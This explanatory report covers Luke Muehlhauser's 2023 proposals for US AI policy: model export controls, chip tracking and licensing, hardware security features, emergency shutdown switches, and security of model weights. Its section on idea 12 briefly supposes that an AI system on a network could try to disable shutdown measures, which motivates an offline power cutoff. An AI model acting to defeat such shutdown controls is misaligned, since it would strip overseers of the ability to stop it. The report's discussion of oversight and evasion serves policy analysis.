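# The US AI Policy Ideas of Open Philanthropy's AI Governance Staff in 2023

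## 2015 to early 2023: a funder without settled policy goals

Open Philanthropy was an American grantmaking organization that began to fund work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in 2015. On April 17, 2023, the head of its AI governance grantmaking, Luke Muehlhauser, published twelve proposals for the US government, including licenses to develop the most capable AI models, tracking of the chips that train them, and compulsory safety tests. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) described the proposals as his own opinions, not his employer's, and wrote that none had received sufficient scrutiny. He held no public office, but his program funded several of the think tanks and university centers that study such policies, so his guesses about government policy interested people who would not have read an ordinary blog post on the subject.

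Less than three years earlier, he had written that it was hard to name any policy goal that would clearly help. In the years before the list, the staff had money for AI governance but very few goals they were willing to back.

### The funder, its donors and its staff

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It became an independent organization in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Good Ventures has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, and for most of its history the Open Philanthropy team worked mainly as the foundation's "outsourced staff," according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name*. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025, after it had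 begun to advise a growing number of other donors. By then it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014 to causes ranging from global health to farm animal welfare, according to Coefficient Giving (2025).

Its AI program had two parts. One funded technical research on alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what their designers want. The other funded AI governance, work on the laws, norms, institutions and politics that shape AI's effects on society. Muehlhauser, who led the governance part, had joined in 2015 as a research analyst after running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley (Coefficient Giving, *Luke Muehlhauser*). He kept the US policy portfolio until July 2026, when Caleb Watney, co-founder of a Washington think tank, took it over. Muehlhauser's team then turned to AI governance more broadly and to international policy (Coefficient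 Giving, *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026).

The funder also had ties to two companies that any US rule on advanced AI would affect. Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI in 2017, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from that year until 2021, as Fortune (2025) reported. Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, is president of Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees started. Karnofsky announced his move to a think tank in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, and gave the marriage as one reason he wanted less ambiguity about his role in funding decisions. Anthropic later hired him.

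Moskovitz invested in the $124 million round that Anthropic announced as its first. Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board when he published the list. In a footnote to it, he disclosed the seat and said that he held no shares in the company, received no pay from it, and was not expressing its opinions. An unpaid director without shares has no direct financial stake in the company's success but still owes it a director's duties, so some conflict of interest remained. Critics soon argued that licensing favored firms close to Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser later gave up the seat to concentrate on his work at Open Philanthropy, according to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*.

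### Terms that the policy debate relies on

Developers train a modern AI model by running a very large number of arithmetic operations on a very large amount of data. The total number of operations is the model's training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A chip's speed, by contrast, is measured in operations per second.

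A leading AI chip in 2023 could perform roughly 10^15 operations per second. A computing cluster is a set of chips linked closely enough to train one model together. If a cluster of 10,000 of these chips ran for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40 percent of full speed, it would perform 10^15 × 10,000 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Proposals about chips and proposals about models often come together because an official who knows how many chips a company has, and how long it runs them, can estimate the largest model the company could have trained.

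Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it has the model without paying to train it, so the theft of weights counts as a policy problem as well as a commercial one.

A frontier AI model is a highly general model near the limit of current capability. Muehlhauser suggested that a rule could define these as models whose capabilities pass some threshold or, more simply, as models whose training compute passes one, such as the amount of compute $1 billion could buy in April 2023. A compute threshold lets developers know before training starts whether the rule applies, but compute is only a proxy for danger. Muehlhauser noted that someone with access to a large model might use its answers to train a much smaller model of similar performance, which could then fall below the threshold.

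Governments can attach different obligations to a model or a cluster above such a threshold:

- A license is permission without which the activity is unlawful. The developer waits for the government to agree, and the government can refuse.
- Registration puts the developer or the cluster on an official list. The government learns who is active, but the developer needs nobody's approval to go ahead.
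- A reporting duty obliges the developer to tell the government about an activity, such as a large training run or the results of a safety test. It too leaves the decision with the developer.

A policy's legal form matters as much as what it requires. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, within powers that the Constitution or Congress has already granted, and the next president can revoke it. An agency rule is a binding regulation issued under an existing statute, usually after the agency has invited public comment. A bill is a proposal with no legal force until the legislature passes it and either the president (or, in a state, the governor) signs it or the legislature overrides a veto. It then becomes a statute, which stands until a later law or a court removes it.

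These distinctions affect how much of an idea can be carried out without Congress. A full federal regime for tracking and licensing frontier models and the hardware behind them would almost certainly need new legislation, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, but a president could achieve some of the same goals with existing powers, such as the Defense Production Act and the export control regulations.

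### The 2020 position: a good policy might do harm

In 2020 Muehlhauser explained his program's purpose in an essay for Open Philanthropy, *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. The essay concerned what the foundation called transformative AI, meaning software with an impact on the world at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution. The program aimed to raise the odds that this technology would turn out well, and above all to lower the risk of catastrophe. To do that it needed intermediate goals, such as a law, a technical standard, or an agreement between companies. These had to be concrete enough to work toward in the next few years, and achieving them had to improve the long-term outcome.

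Muehlhauser could name few policy goals to pursue. For many goals, he did not know whether achieving them would help or hurt, which he called "sign uncertainty." This was a bigger obstacle for him than the difficulty of getting good policies passed.

In his example, tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe might lead developers there to test more carefully and release later, which would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Or it might give an advantage to developers in states with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation, in which case a successful campaign for regulation would have increased the risk. The outcome depends largely on how far ahead the regulated developers are, whether talent and hardware can move, and whether other governments copy the rules. He was similarly unsure about the speed of AI development in general. Faster progress might bring economic growth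 and a less zero-sum politics, or it might leave too little time to test the technology and prepare institutions for it.

A footnote gives the arithmetic for a hypothetical $1 million grant. If the grant has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of social benefit and a 60 percent chance of achieving nothing, its expected value is 40 units, at $25,000 per unit. If the chance of success stays the same but there is also a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value drops to 20 units and each unit costs $50,000, even though success is still twice as likely as harm. At a 30 percent chance of harm, each unit costs $100,000, and at 40 percent the grant's expected value is zero.

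Open Philanthropy followed what it called hits-based giving, in which a few large successes make up for many failures. Grants that do harm are a much bigger problem for this strategy than grants that achieve nothing. Because the foundation set a minimum expected benefit per dollar, a policy goal could fall short of it even when staff thought the goal more likely to help than to harm. Muehlhauser added that he encountered this problem more often in AI governance than in some other areas, including technical alignment research.

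The same numbers may explain why a funder in this position would pay for research first, although he does not extend the calculation that far in his footnote. If a study could reliably identify the harmful cases in advance, the funder could skip them and recover the 20 lost units. More lobbying could not do that, because a stronger campaign makes both the good and the bad outcome more likely.

About seven months later, Muehlhauser was, if anything, gloomier. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name lukeprog (2021), he addressed readers who already shared his concern for the very long-run future (longtermism). He wrote that his team had struggled since about 2015 to find enough grants worth making. He said that few people had both the motivation and the skills, that nobody knew which intermediate goals were worth pursuing, and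 that it was hard even to define research projects that would settle the matter. After hundreds of hours of discussion with other veterans of the field, he reported "very little consensus" on which goals would do net good, and possibly less than a few years before. They disagreed even on the basic question of whether faster or slower AI progress meant less existential risk.

One reader, weeatquince, objected that the work looked neglected as well as hard, since there wasn't even a list of plausible goals or an exercise in building agreement on them. The complaint was fair, and Open Philanthropy later paid for something close to what weeatquince had in mind.

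### What the doubt led the staff to fund

In the meantime, the program invested in knowledge, people and institutions. Its grants funded research on how AI might develop and which goals would help, training and career advice, and advice for governments and companies. They also supported the few goals the staff already trusted, such as better methods for gaining high assurance in AI systems. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, the foundation's later account of the period, Berger and Oehlsen attribute this pattern to the same uncertainty. They add that the staff gave grantees considerable freedom and knowingly funded people who disagreed about the risks and the remedies.

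The 2020 essay lists 37 grants from 2015 to 2020 with at least some bearing on AI governance, 17 of them from 2020. Muehlhauser roughly guessed that in 22 of the 37, more than 90 percent of the money went to governance work. The grants supported GovAI, a research group at Oxford; the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who worked on AI governance at Yale and then Oxford; studies at security think tanks such as the Center for a New American Security; and the Wilson Center's AI seminars for congressional staff. The list also includes the 2017 grant to OpenAI, for which Muehlhauser put the governance share between 35 and 90 percent. By 2021 the foundation also ran a technology policy fellowship for people who knew little about how policy is made.

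Muehlhauser had a historical example of how such spending might succeed. As the Soviet Union broke up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations financed a study of what could happen to its nuclear weapons. The researchers briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and one researcher helped draft the law that paid for dismantling more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser used the example only to show that well-prepared experts could matter a great deal when a political opening came, and he cautioned that he was not comparing AI to loose nuclear weapons.

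The largest attempt to prepare experts of this kind was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. It received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding at the time, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). CSET advised government on technology competition between great powers and published data on the semiconductor supply chain. Muehlhauser thought one of its supply chain studies had slightly raised the odds of a good outcome, and in 2021 he named the center's semiconductor research among the most informative work of recent years.

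CSET also sent people into government. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022 and brought in Benjamin Buchanan, who ran the center's project on AI and cybersecurity. Buchanan joined under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow staff from universities and think tanks. Georgetown kept paying his salary, and the government reimbursed the university. He then played a leading role in the decision to restrict sales of high-end chips to China.

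Senator Ted Cruz argued in 2024 that arrangements of this sort let funders shape federal policy from inside. Buchanan answered that he had followed every ethics rule and had reported only to the president and senior White House staff. The documents show how people the foundation had supported reached positions of influence, which was the purpose of funding them, but don't establish that anyone at the foundation told them what to do there. The *Examiner* itself acknowledged that donors often back people who already agree with them. Muehlhauser still saw "both pros and cons" in the chip controls six months after they took effect, which is also some evidence against such direction.

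### What had changed by April 2023

The US export controls of October 2022 covered high-end chips and the equipment that makes them. They bear directly on Muehlhauser's worry from 2020, because regulation at home can push AI development abroad only if developers there can get the hardware. Muehlhauser wrote in the list that the controls might be a necessary complement to some of his ideas, since they helped keep the chip supply chain unified, so that later safeguards could apply to all of it. He also saw them as a model for international rules, in which the United States acts first and then persuades other important countries to join. The controls also included a technical definition of an advanced chip that other policies could use.

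In October and November 2022, the research organization Rethink Priorities sent out its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which Open Philanthropy had commissioned. It went to 229 people whom the researchers believed to be knowledgeable about AI governance from a longtermist point of view, and 107 of them (47 percent) replied. Respondents said how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible intermediate goals and could suggest others. They also described their "theory of victory", the broad plan by which humanity might get through the arrival of transformative AI, and estimated when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to lead to existential catastrophe.

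*Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023) announced the study on March 17, 2023, but readers, including policymakers, had to request access to the folder containing the summary of results until July, when anyone with the link could open it. The respondents came from one small field and were chosen for their interest in its particular concerns, so even strong agreement among them would not have shown that experts on technology policy at large agreed. Muehlhauser cited the survey in a footnote to his list as further reading on intermediate goals.

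The *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* became dated quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. In a comment on the survey, one of its researchers regretted that the replies came from before ChatGPT, which had opened "various policy windows" and would make some of the report's omissions look odd. Many people were now asking Muehlhauser for policy ideas, and he had seen how suddenly the political landscape could shift. OpenAI's published account of its safety work on GPT-4 also gave him an example of the testing he thought the law should require.

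The day after the list appeared, he added a paragraph on why he favored regulating AI even though he thought the United States generally has too much regulation. He wrote that half of the experts who answered a survey saw a reasonable chance that AI would lead to outcomes that were "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". This finding is weaker than it first sounds, because experts can see a reasonable chance of disaster without expecting one, and those who answered may have been more or less worried than those who didn't. But he used the figure to argue for ambitious regulation in general, not for any particular rule, and that argument doesn't require a precise figure.

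The problem of 2020 was still unsolved when Muehlhauser wrote the April 2023 list. He warned that any of the twelve ideas might prove harmful on closer analysis or in practice, even if his picture of the risks was right. A year earlier, he had weakly favored subsidies for American chipmaking and public funding for AI research. By the time he wrote the list, he weakly expected both to do net harm because they would probably bring transformative AI sooner, though he said more analysis could change his mind again.

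## April 2023: ideas for controlling models, chips and computing clusters

Muehlhauser listed his twelve ideas in no particular order and said that none was original to him. As far as he knew, nobody had worked out any of them in enough detail to implement immediately, although experts had begun to draft the details of most. He gave little of his reasoning and wrote that the post "isn't intended to (and shouldn't) convince anyone." Readers with useful skills, contacts or money could offer help through a short form. Most of the ideas run to only two to four sentences, so readers have to fill in much of how each would work, partly from what specialists published later.

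In a footnote, he gave one reason for his selection. He thought it more important to create the ability to slow AI progress during the most dangerous period, which he placed in the future, than to slow it in 2023. He therefore had not prioritized measures such as a law denying developers the "fair use" defense for their training data, which might slow the industry but would do little else about the risks that worried him. Ideas 1, 2, 3, 4 and 12 fit this reasoning well because they would let the government know who had the chips and models, refuse permission for some uses, and stop a training run in an emergency.

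### Idea 1: export controls on models

Idea 1 would control the export of frontier AI models to any destination. Unlike the 2022 chip controls, which were aimed mainly at China, it would require approval for transfers to allies too. Muehlhauser did not describe the procedure, but presumably a developer would apply for an export license, as chip sellers do, and the government could refuse. The purpose is to limit proliferation, the spread of a dangerous model to people whom neither its developer nor the US government can supervise.

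A control on weights alone would not cover the access to models that developers sell through an application programming interface (API). The customer sends questions over the internet and gets answers, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Muehlhauser wanted to restrict this access "in some ways," because customers might use the answers to train a smaller copy of the model.

### What $1 billion of compute meant in 2023

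His simpler test for a frontier model was whether its training used as much compute as $1 billion could buy at the time. He gave no figure in FLOP, but a rough conversion is possible if we assume that the developer rents Nvidia A100s, which are older and slower than the chip in the earlier example, for $1.50 an hour each. We also assume that an A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second and that training uses 40 percent of that speed.

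- In one hour, a chip performs 312 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600, or about 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP.
- At $1.50 an hour, $1 billion pays for about 667 million chip-hours.
- Multiplied together, these give about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

To spend the money in 90 days, the developer would need about 309,000 of these chips. The total computation is ten times that of the earlier example of 10,000 newer chips running for 90 days, and three times the 10^26 FLOP at which Executive Order 14110 later set its main reporting duty. At $3 an hour, the same money buys only 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and a company that owns its chips would calculate its costs differently. A law would be easier to apply if it specified the number of operations instead of a cost.

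The choice between dollars and FLOP matters more as time passes. Suppose that the price of an operation halves every two years, which is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic and not a forecast:

| Year | Compute that $1 billion buys | Cost of 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | $1 billion |
| 2025 | 6 × 10^26 FLOP | $500 million |
| 2027 | 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP | $250 million |
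| 2029 | 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP | $125 million |

A threshold fixed at $1 billion would limit the rule to the same few big spenders, but as computing got cheaper, a model that needed a license in 2023 would no longer need one in 2025. A threshold fixed at 3 × 10^26 FLOP would keep that model covered and extend the rule to smaller and smaller companies. Muehlhauser wrote of what $1 billion "can buy today," which suggests he meant a fixed amount of compute.

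The same amount of compute can produce more dangerous models as algorithms improve. Developers can reach a given capability with fewer operations, so a later model might match one trained at the 2023 threshold while using far less compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) count this among the main limits of any compute-based policy in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They also point out that some narrow models could be dangerous although they need little compute.

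Prices can also rise. Tom's Hardware reported in autumn 2026, in *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, that A100 servers had tripled in price and can cost up to $82,000, although the chip is five years old. If the hourly rent in the example also tripled, $1 billion would buy only 10^26 FLOP, and a threshold fixed in dollars would cover models trained with a third as much compute. The price of one old chip is a poor guide to the price of compute in general, since newer chips do more work per dollar, but a developer would have trouble planning around a legal threshold that moved with the chip market.

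### Ideas 2 and 3: chips and clusters

Chips are physical objects, which makes them easier to control than weights, data and algorithms, which are easy to copy. Sastry and colleagues, 19 authors including staff of OpenAI and GovAI, give four reasons why governments can regulate AI through chips. Large clusters are easy to detect because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Sellers can withhold chips from particular buyers. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. Finally, a few companies dominate several steps of chip production, so a rule addressed to those companies reaches nearly every chip.

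Under idea 3, the government would track every chip above a capability threshold and require a license to bring large numbers of them together. Muehlhauser suggested using the threshold in the October 2022 export controls. He did not specify how many chips would require a license, only that he meant enough to train frontier models at reasonable cost. The tracking is meant to ensure that the government notices any dangerous concentration of computing power, and the license would let it refuse to allow one.

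A few months later, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) proposed a chip registry with random checks on buyers in *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, a response to a White House request for comments. They worked at GovAI, which Open Philanthropy had funded. Their version of the registry would help enforce the export controls. Random checks can detect large-scale resale by inspecting only a few chips. If a buyer has secretly resold 10 percent of a large shipment and an inspector asks to see 20 random chips, the chance that at least one is missing is about 88 percent. If the buyer has resold only 1 percent, the chance drops to 18 percent, so the checks would often miss small-scale resale.

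A registry shows who owns a chip but not who is using it, and many AI developers rent chips from cloud companies. Schuett and colleagues therefore wanted a know-your-customer rule for very large purchases of computing power, similar to banks' duty to identify their clients.

Idea 2 would require chipmakers to build hardware security features into their most advanced chips. Muehlhauser suggested using these features to check compliance with export controls and domestic rules, monitor a chip's activity without exposing trade secrets, limit what it can do, and shut it down remotely in an emergency. Without them, a government might have no practical way to check compliance or enforce its rules once the chips had been sold.

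His example of a limit on use involved the interconnect, the link through which chips exchange data. Chips that train one large model have to share intermediate results constantly. If a chip could communicate at high speed with only a few others, its owner could still run finished models or train small ones, but could not add it to a cluster of thousands. Sastry and colleagues also describe "multiparty control," in which a risky training run would need the consent of more than one party. They wrote in 2024 that some proposals in the field were already being piloted while others still needed fundamental research, and they disagreed among themselves about which proposals were desirable.

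The economist Tyler Cowen objected to idea 2. In a reply that a reader copied into the comments on Lizka's forum post *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy (Luke Muehlhauser)* (2023), he called it a proposal for "a complete surveillance society, at least as far as computers are concerned," and asked whether he would still be able to bring in a computer from Mexico. The idea covered only cutting-edge chips, so it would not have applied to ordinary laptops, and Sastry and colleagues also recommend leaving small-scale and non-AI computing alone. But part of his objection still holds, because anyone who can read the activity of data-center chips, or switch them off, has considerable power over the companies that depend on them. Sastry and colleagues also warn about threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and the concentration of power.

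### Ideas 4 and 12: permission to train and the power to stop

Idea 4 would make it unlawful to develop a frontier AI model without a license. The government would consider each model that crossed the threshold, even if the company trained it on a licensed cluster. A company could train dozens of models on one such cluster, some harmless and some not. Muehlhauser wanted officials to know about dangerous projects and have more control over the spread of the results. He did not say what an applicant would have to prove or which agency would decide.

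Schuett and colleagues were more cautious. They recommended that developers report large training runs, starting with a voluntary pilot program, and wrote that releasing frontier models, and potentially even developing them, "may require a license" in the future. They weren't sure the next generation of models would justify requiring one. The wider dispute over licensing lasted for much of 2023.

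Idea 12 would create ways to shut down large clusters and training runs quickly. Muehlhauser suggested a power cutoff switch with no connection to any network. An intruder on the network, whether a person or an AI system, could not disable such a switch. He believed most data centers lacked one, and cited a fire that destroyed a data center in Strasbourg and was worse because the site had no such switch. Remote shutdown through the chips was another option, though a cyberattack could interrupt it.

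Muehlhauser wrote that the government could require shutdown measures for clusters and training runs above certain thresholds, but he didn't say what would count as an emergency or who could declare one. Cutting the power to a cluster would stop a training run, but it wouldn't erase copies of the weights saved on disk or affect a copy already running in another data center.

In a comment on Lizka's post, a reader called MathiasKB argued that developing a good shutdown procedure might be as big an obstacle as getting companies to adopt it. He thought a company like OpenAI might use the procedure without being forced to if it were cheap enough.

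### How the ideas depend on one another

A licensing requirement for training works only if the government would notice someone training without a license. Suppose a company declares the 10,000 newer chips of the earlier example. Those chips could reach only a tenth of the threshold worked out above in 90 days, so an official would conclude that the company could not have trained a frontier model in that time. But if the company also has 90,000 unrecorded chips, it could have reached the threshold. This is what Muehlhauser meant when he wrote that undeclared compute could make the other controls moot.

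In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, a 2026 interview for CSET, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If one developer had all of them in a single cluster, and they were only as fast as the A100s above, the cluster could perform 3 × 10^26 FLOP in about two months. But the chips probably went to many buyers, and the estimate is of chips smuggled into China, not of chips in secret clusters inside the United States, where a registry would be easier to enforce.

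The license in idea 4 in turn supports the security requirements in idea 5, which would apply while a model is still in training. One reason Muehlhauser gave for idea 4 is that inspectors cannot check the security of a training run the government doesn't know about. This is a better argument for tracking than for licensing, because a duty to report training runs would also let inspectors find them. The power to refuse a license, or to grant it only if security is adequate, needs a separate defense.

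Hardware features would make several of the other ideas easier to enforce. A chip that could prove its identity and location would help officials check a registry, and a chip they could disable remotely would provide one of the shutdown methods in idea 12. The power switch doesn't need these features, so a government could adopt it alone. The list is unordered, but these dependencies suggest that a government that wanted the whole system would have to start by finding out where the chips are.

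### Four hard cases

Some developers publish their weights so that anyone can download them. Publishing a model online sends it to every country at once, so a control on exports "to anyone" would seem to forbid it for any model above the threshold. In Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023), Cowen asked whether Muehlhauser favored "banning all open source." Most models fall below the threshold and wouldn't be banned, but the list has no exemption for frontier models. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that publication has benefits, since it lets outsiders examine the model and reduces large companies' influence over AI. They argue that it isn't always desirable, because people with the right training can remove a published model's safety restrictions and adapt it for harmful uses. The government could attach conditions to a license before training, but an export rule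 can't recall a file that thousands of people have already downloaded. A US rule would also do little about weights that a foreign company trains and publishes abroad.

Copying a model by training on its API answers is harder to catch. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (a learned number in the model) for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. For a copy with 70 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, this gives 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about 700 times less than the threshold. The copy might not match the original, but if it came close, the compute test would miss it. A developer could identify its customers and limit how much each one may collect, though a determined buyer might spread the questions over many accounts. Cowen asked who the restriction would apply to, and whether it meant everyone who might be a Chinese spy, which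 the list doesn't specify.

Idea 3's definition of a cluster has to account for training across several sites. If the law counted chips building by building, a company could split them between two connected data centers, each below the limit. Sastry and colleagues avoid this by treating any computing that works as a single system as one cluster, wherever its parts are. They note that developers usually keep the chips together because sending data over long distances is inefficient. A November 2026 US Commerce Department rule on foreign access to chips similarly sets its limit for one data center or for linked data centers, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials still have to find out which data centers are linked, and links are harder to see from outside than buildings.

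Tampering with firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, is mainly a problem for idea 2. Muehlhauser thought firmware updates could add the features he wanted to chips already in use, which would save years of waiting for new designs. But an owner who does not want to be monitored has the chip and plenty of time, and might refuse the update, reinstall an old version or keep the chip off the internet. Muehlhauser accepted that some features would resist tampering better if chipmakers built them into the silicon of future chips. Existing chips would then remain uncovered until their owners replaced them.

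### Hardware features from 2024 to 2026

Researchers and companies have developed location checks further than any other function in idea 2. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes one method as the most promising. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a signal to the chip. The chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark. Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if a landmark in Singapore receives the reply within 4 milliseconds of sending its signal, the chip can be no more than 600 kilometers away. A reply from a chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometers away, would take at least 30 milliseconds.

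A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. This gives the method an advantage over GPS, whose signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through data center walls, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The guarantee holds only while the secret key that identifies the chip stays inside it. Anyone who extracted the key could put it in a computer near the landmark, which would then answer in the chip's place.

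IAPS concluded that a software-only version would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Its researchers thought it would work better combined with a central registry, which would link idea 2 to idea 3. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, chips already have the hardware to communicate with landmarks, so Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update, and fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. Muehlhauser's claim about firmware has therefore held up fairly well for this one function.

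Later work is less optimistic about how much the checks would achieve. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) compares the available methods on accuracy, security, repeatability and how well officials could verify the results. It favors signals from landmarks, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious cases. It predicts that the system would produce leads for investigators and raise costs for smugglers, at a price that is "feasible but non-trivial," but it also identifies "significant shortcomings" that it says the debate has neglected. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Singapore from Beijing but not to tell an approved data center from a warehouse across town. Chips stored without power also send no reply.

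Hoefer's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking could also create new security vulnerabilities and impose large costs on trusted American firms while doing little to stop Chinese developers. He prefers better vetting of customers and closer oversight of resellers and cloud services. These measures could be used alongside location checks, and the CSET researchers don't claim that the checks would work alone.

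In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the location requirements in a bill called the Chip Security Act as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that tracking chips was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

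An announcement by Nvidia soon gave some support to his version. On November 30, 2026, the company said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify the identity and location of their products for government audits. The software then covered more than 100,000 data-center chips, at most about 1 percent of the "tens of millions" of processors that Nvidia had recently claimed were in service in approved countries. Nvidia gave no starting date for the requirement.

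Fleet Intelligence runs on the customer's servers, collects data on the chips but cannot change anything, and sends the data to a cloud service that Nvidia operates, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On the two newest generations of chips, it can also prove cryptographically that the components are genuine. For their own system, the CSET researchers recommended instead that a certified third party run the servers, because a company has a conflict of interest when it checks on its own customers. Location data also cannot show who is using a chip, since a Chinese developer can rent computing in Malaysia without importing anything.

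The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would allow periodic on-site audits, or certificates from an American company that all its chips are accounted for, as alternatives to signals from landmarks. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a smuggler might have time to move the evidence. Rehman admits to having no experience in law, but the point is sound. The chip registry that the GovAI researchers proposed in 2023 would have used random checks. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to put the bill into the annual defense act, which had not yet passed.

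The bill would require much less than idea 2 as Muehlhauser described it. Its text cannot be read to require a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism," according to *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for it. Officials who located a smuggled chip would not be able to turn it off. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require operators of advanced chips to have a license and each chip to verify that license before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

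## April 2023: ideas for security, testing, reporting and liability

Ideas 5, 6 and 10 would impose requirements on the companies that develop frontier models. Under ideas 7 and 8, the government would fund research without imposing requirements on anyone. Idea 9 would change what agreements those companies may make with one another, and idea 11 would change what they owe to people harmed by their models.

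### Idea 5: protecting the weights

Idea 5 would require developers to protect frontier models with "extra-stringent" cyber, physical and personnel security, both during and after training. This is meant to prevent theft, because a thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

Muehlhauser did not say how much security would be enough. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization, gave the most detailed answer a year later in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, had co-written an interim version in 2023. RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and collected 38 ways to steal weights, most of which attackers had already used on real targets. The methods range from a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a device to bribery and armed break-ins. RAND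 also counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of models among the most capable of their time. One of its examples, a Meta language model, leaked online in March 2023, about a month before Muehlhauser's list.

The report defines five security levels (SLs), each by the attackers it should usually stop. The table lists a few of the measures at each level.

| Level | Attackers | Cyber | Physical | Personnel |
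|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication | A cloud provider's data center | Basic training for new staff |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights stored only on servers | Guards and visitor logs | Regular training and drills |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying harder | Searches for unauthorized devices | A program to detect insider threats |
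| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave | No personal devices near the weights | Occasional integrity tests |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network | Supervision of everyone with access | Protection for executives and key staff |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. A company needs all three kinds of protection because a thief can exploit a gap in any of them. A company with excellent software can still lose the weights to an employee who takes a bribe, or to a thief who finds a forgotten copy on a less secure server. SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level.

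The hardware limit at SL4 works because the weights are so much larger than the text a model produces. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the hardware lets out no more than 1 megabyte a second. An intruder would need about 23 days to copy them, while the same connection could carry more than 100,000 words of answers every second. Some of the experts thought such limits extremely useful and nearly harmless to customers, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

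The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They disagreed about SL3 mainly in the details, so it is the easiest level to justify as a legal minimum for now, though it would leave frontier models exposed to the foreign governments that have the most use for them.

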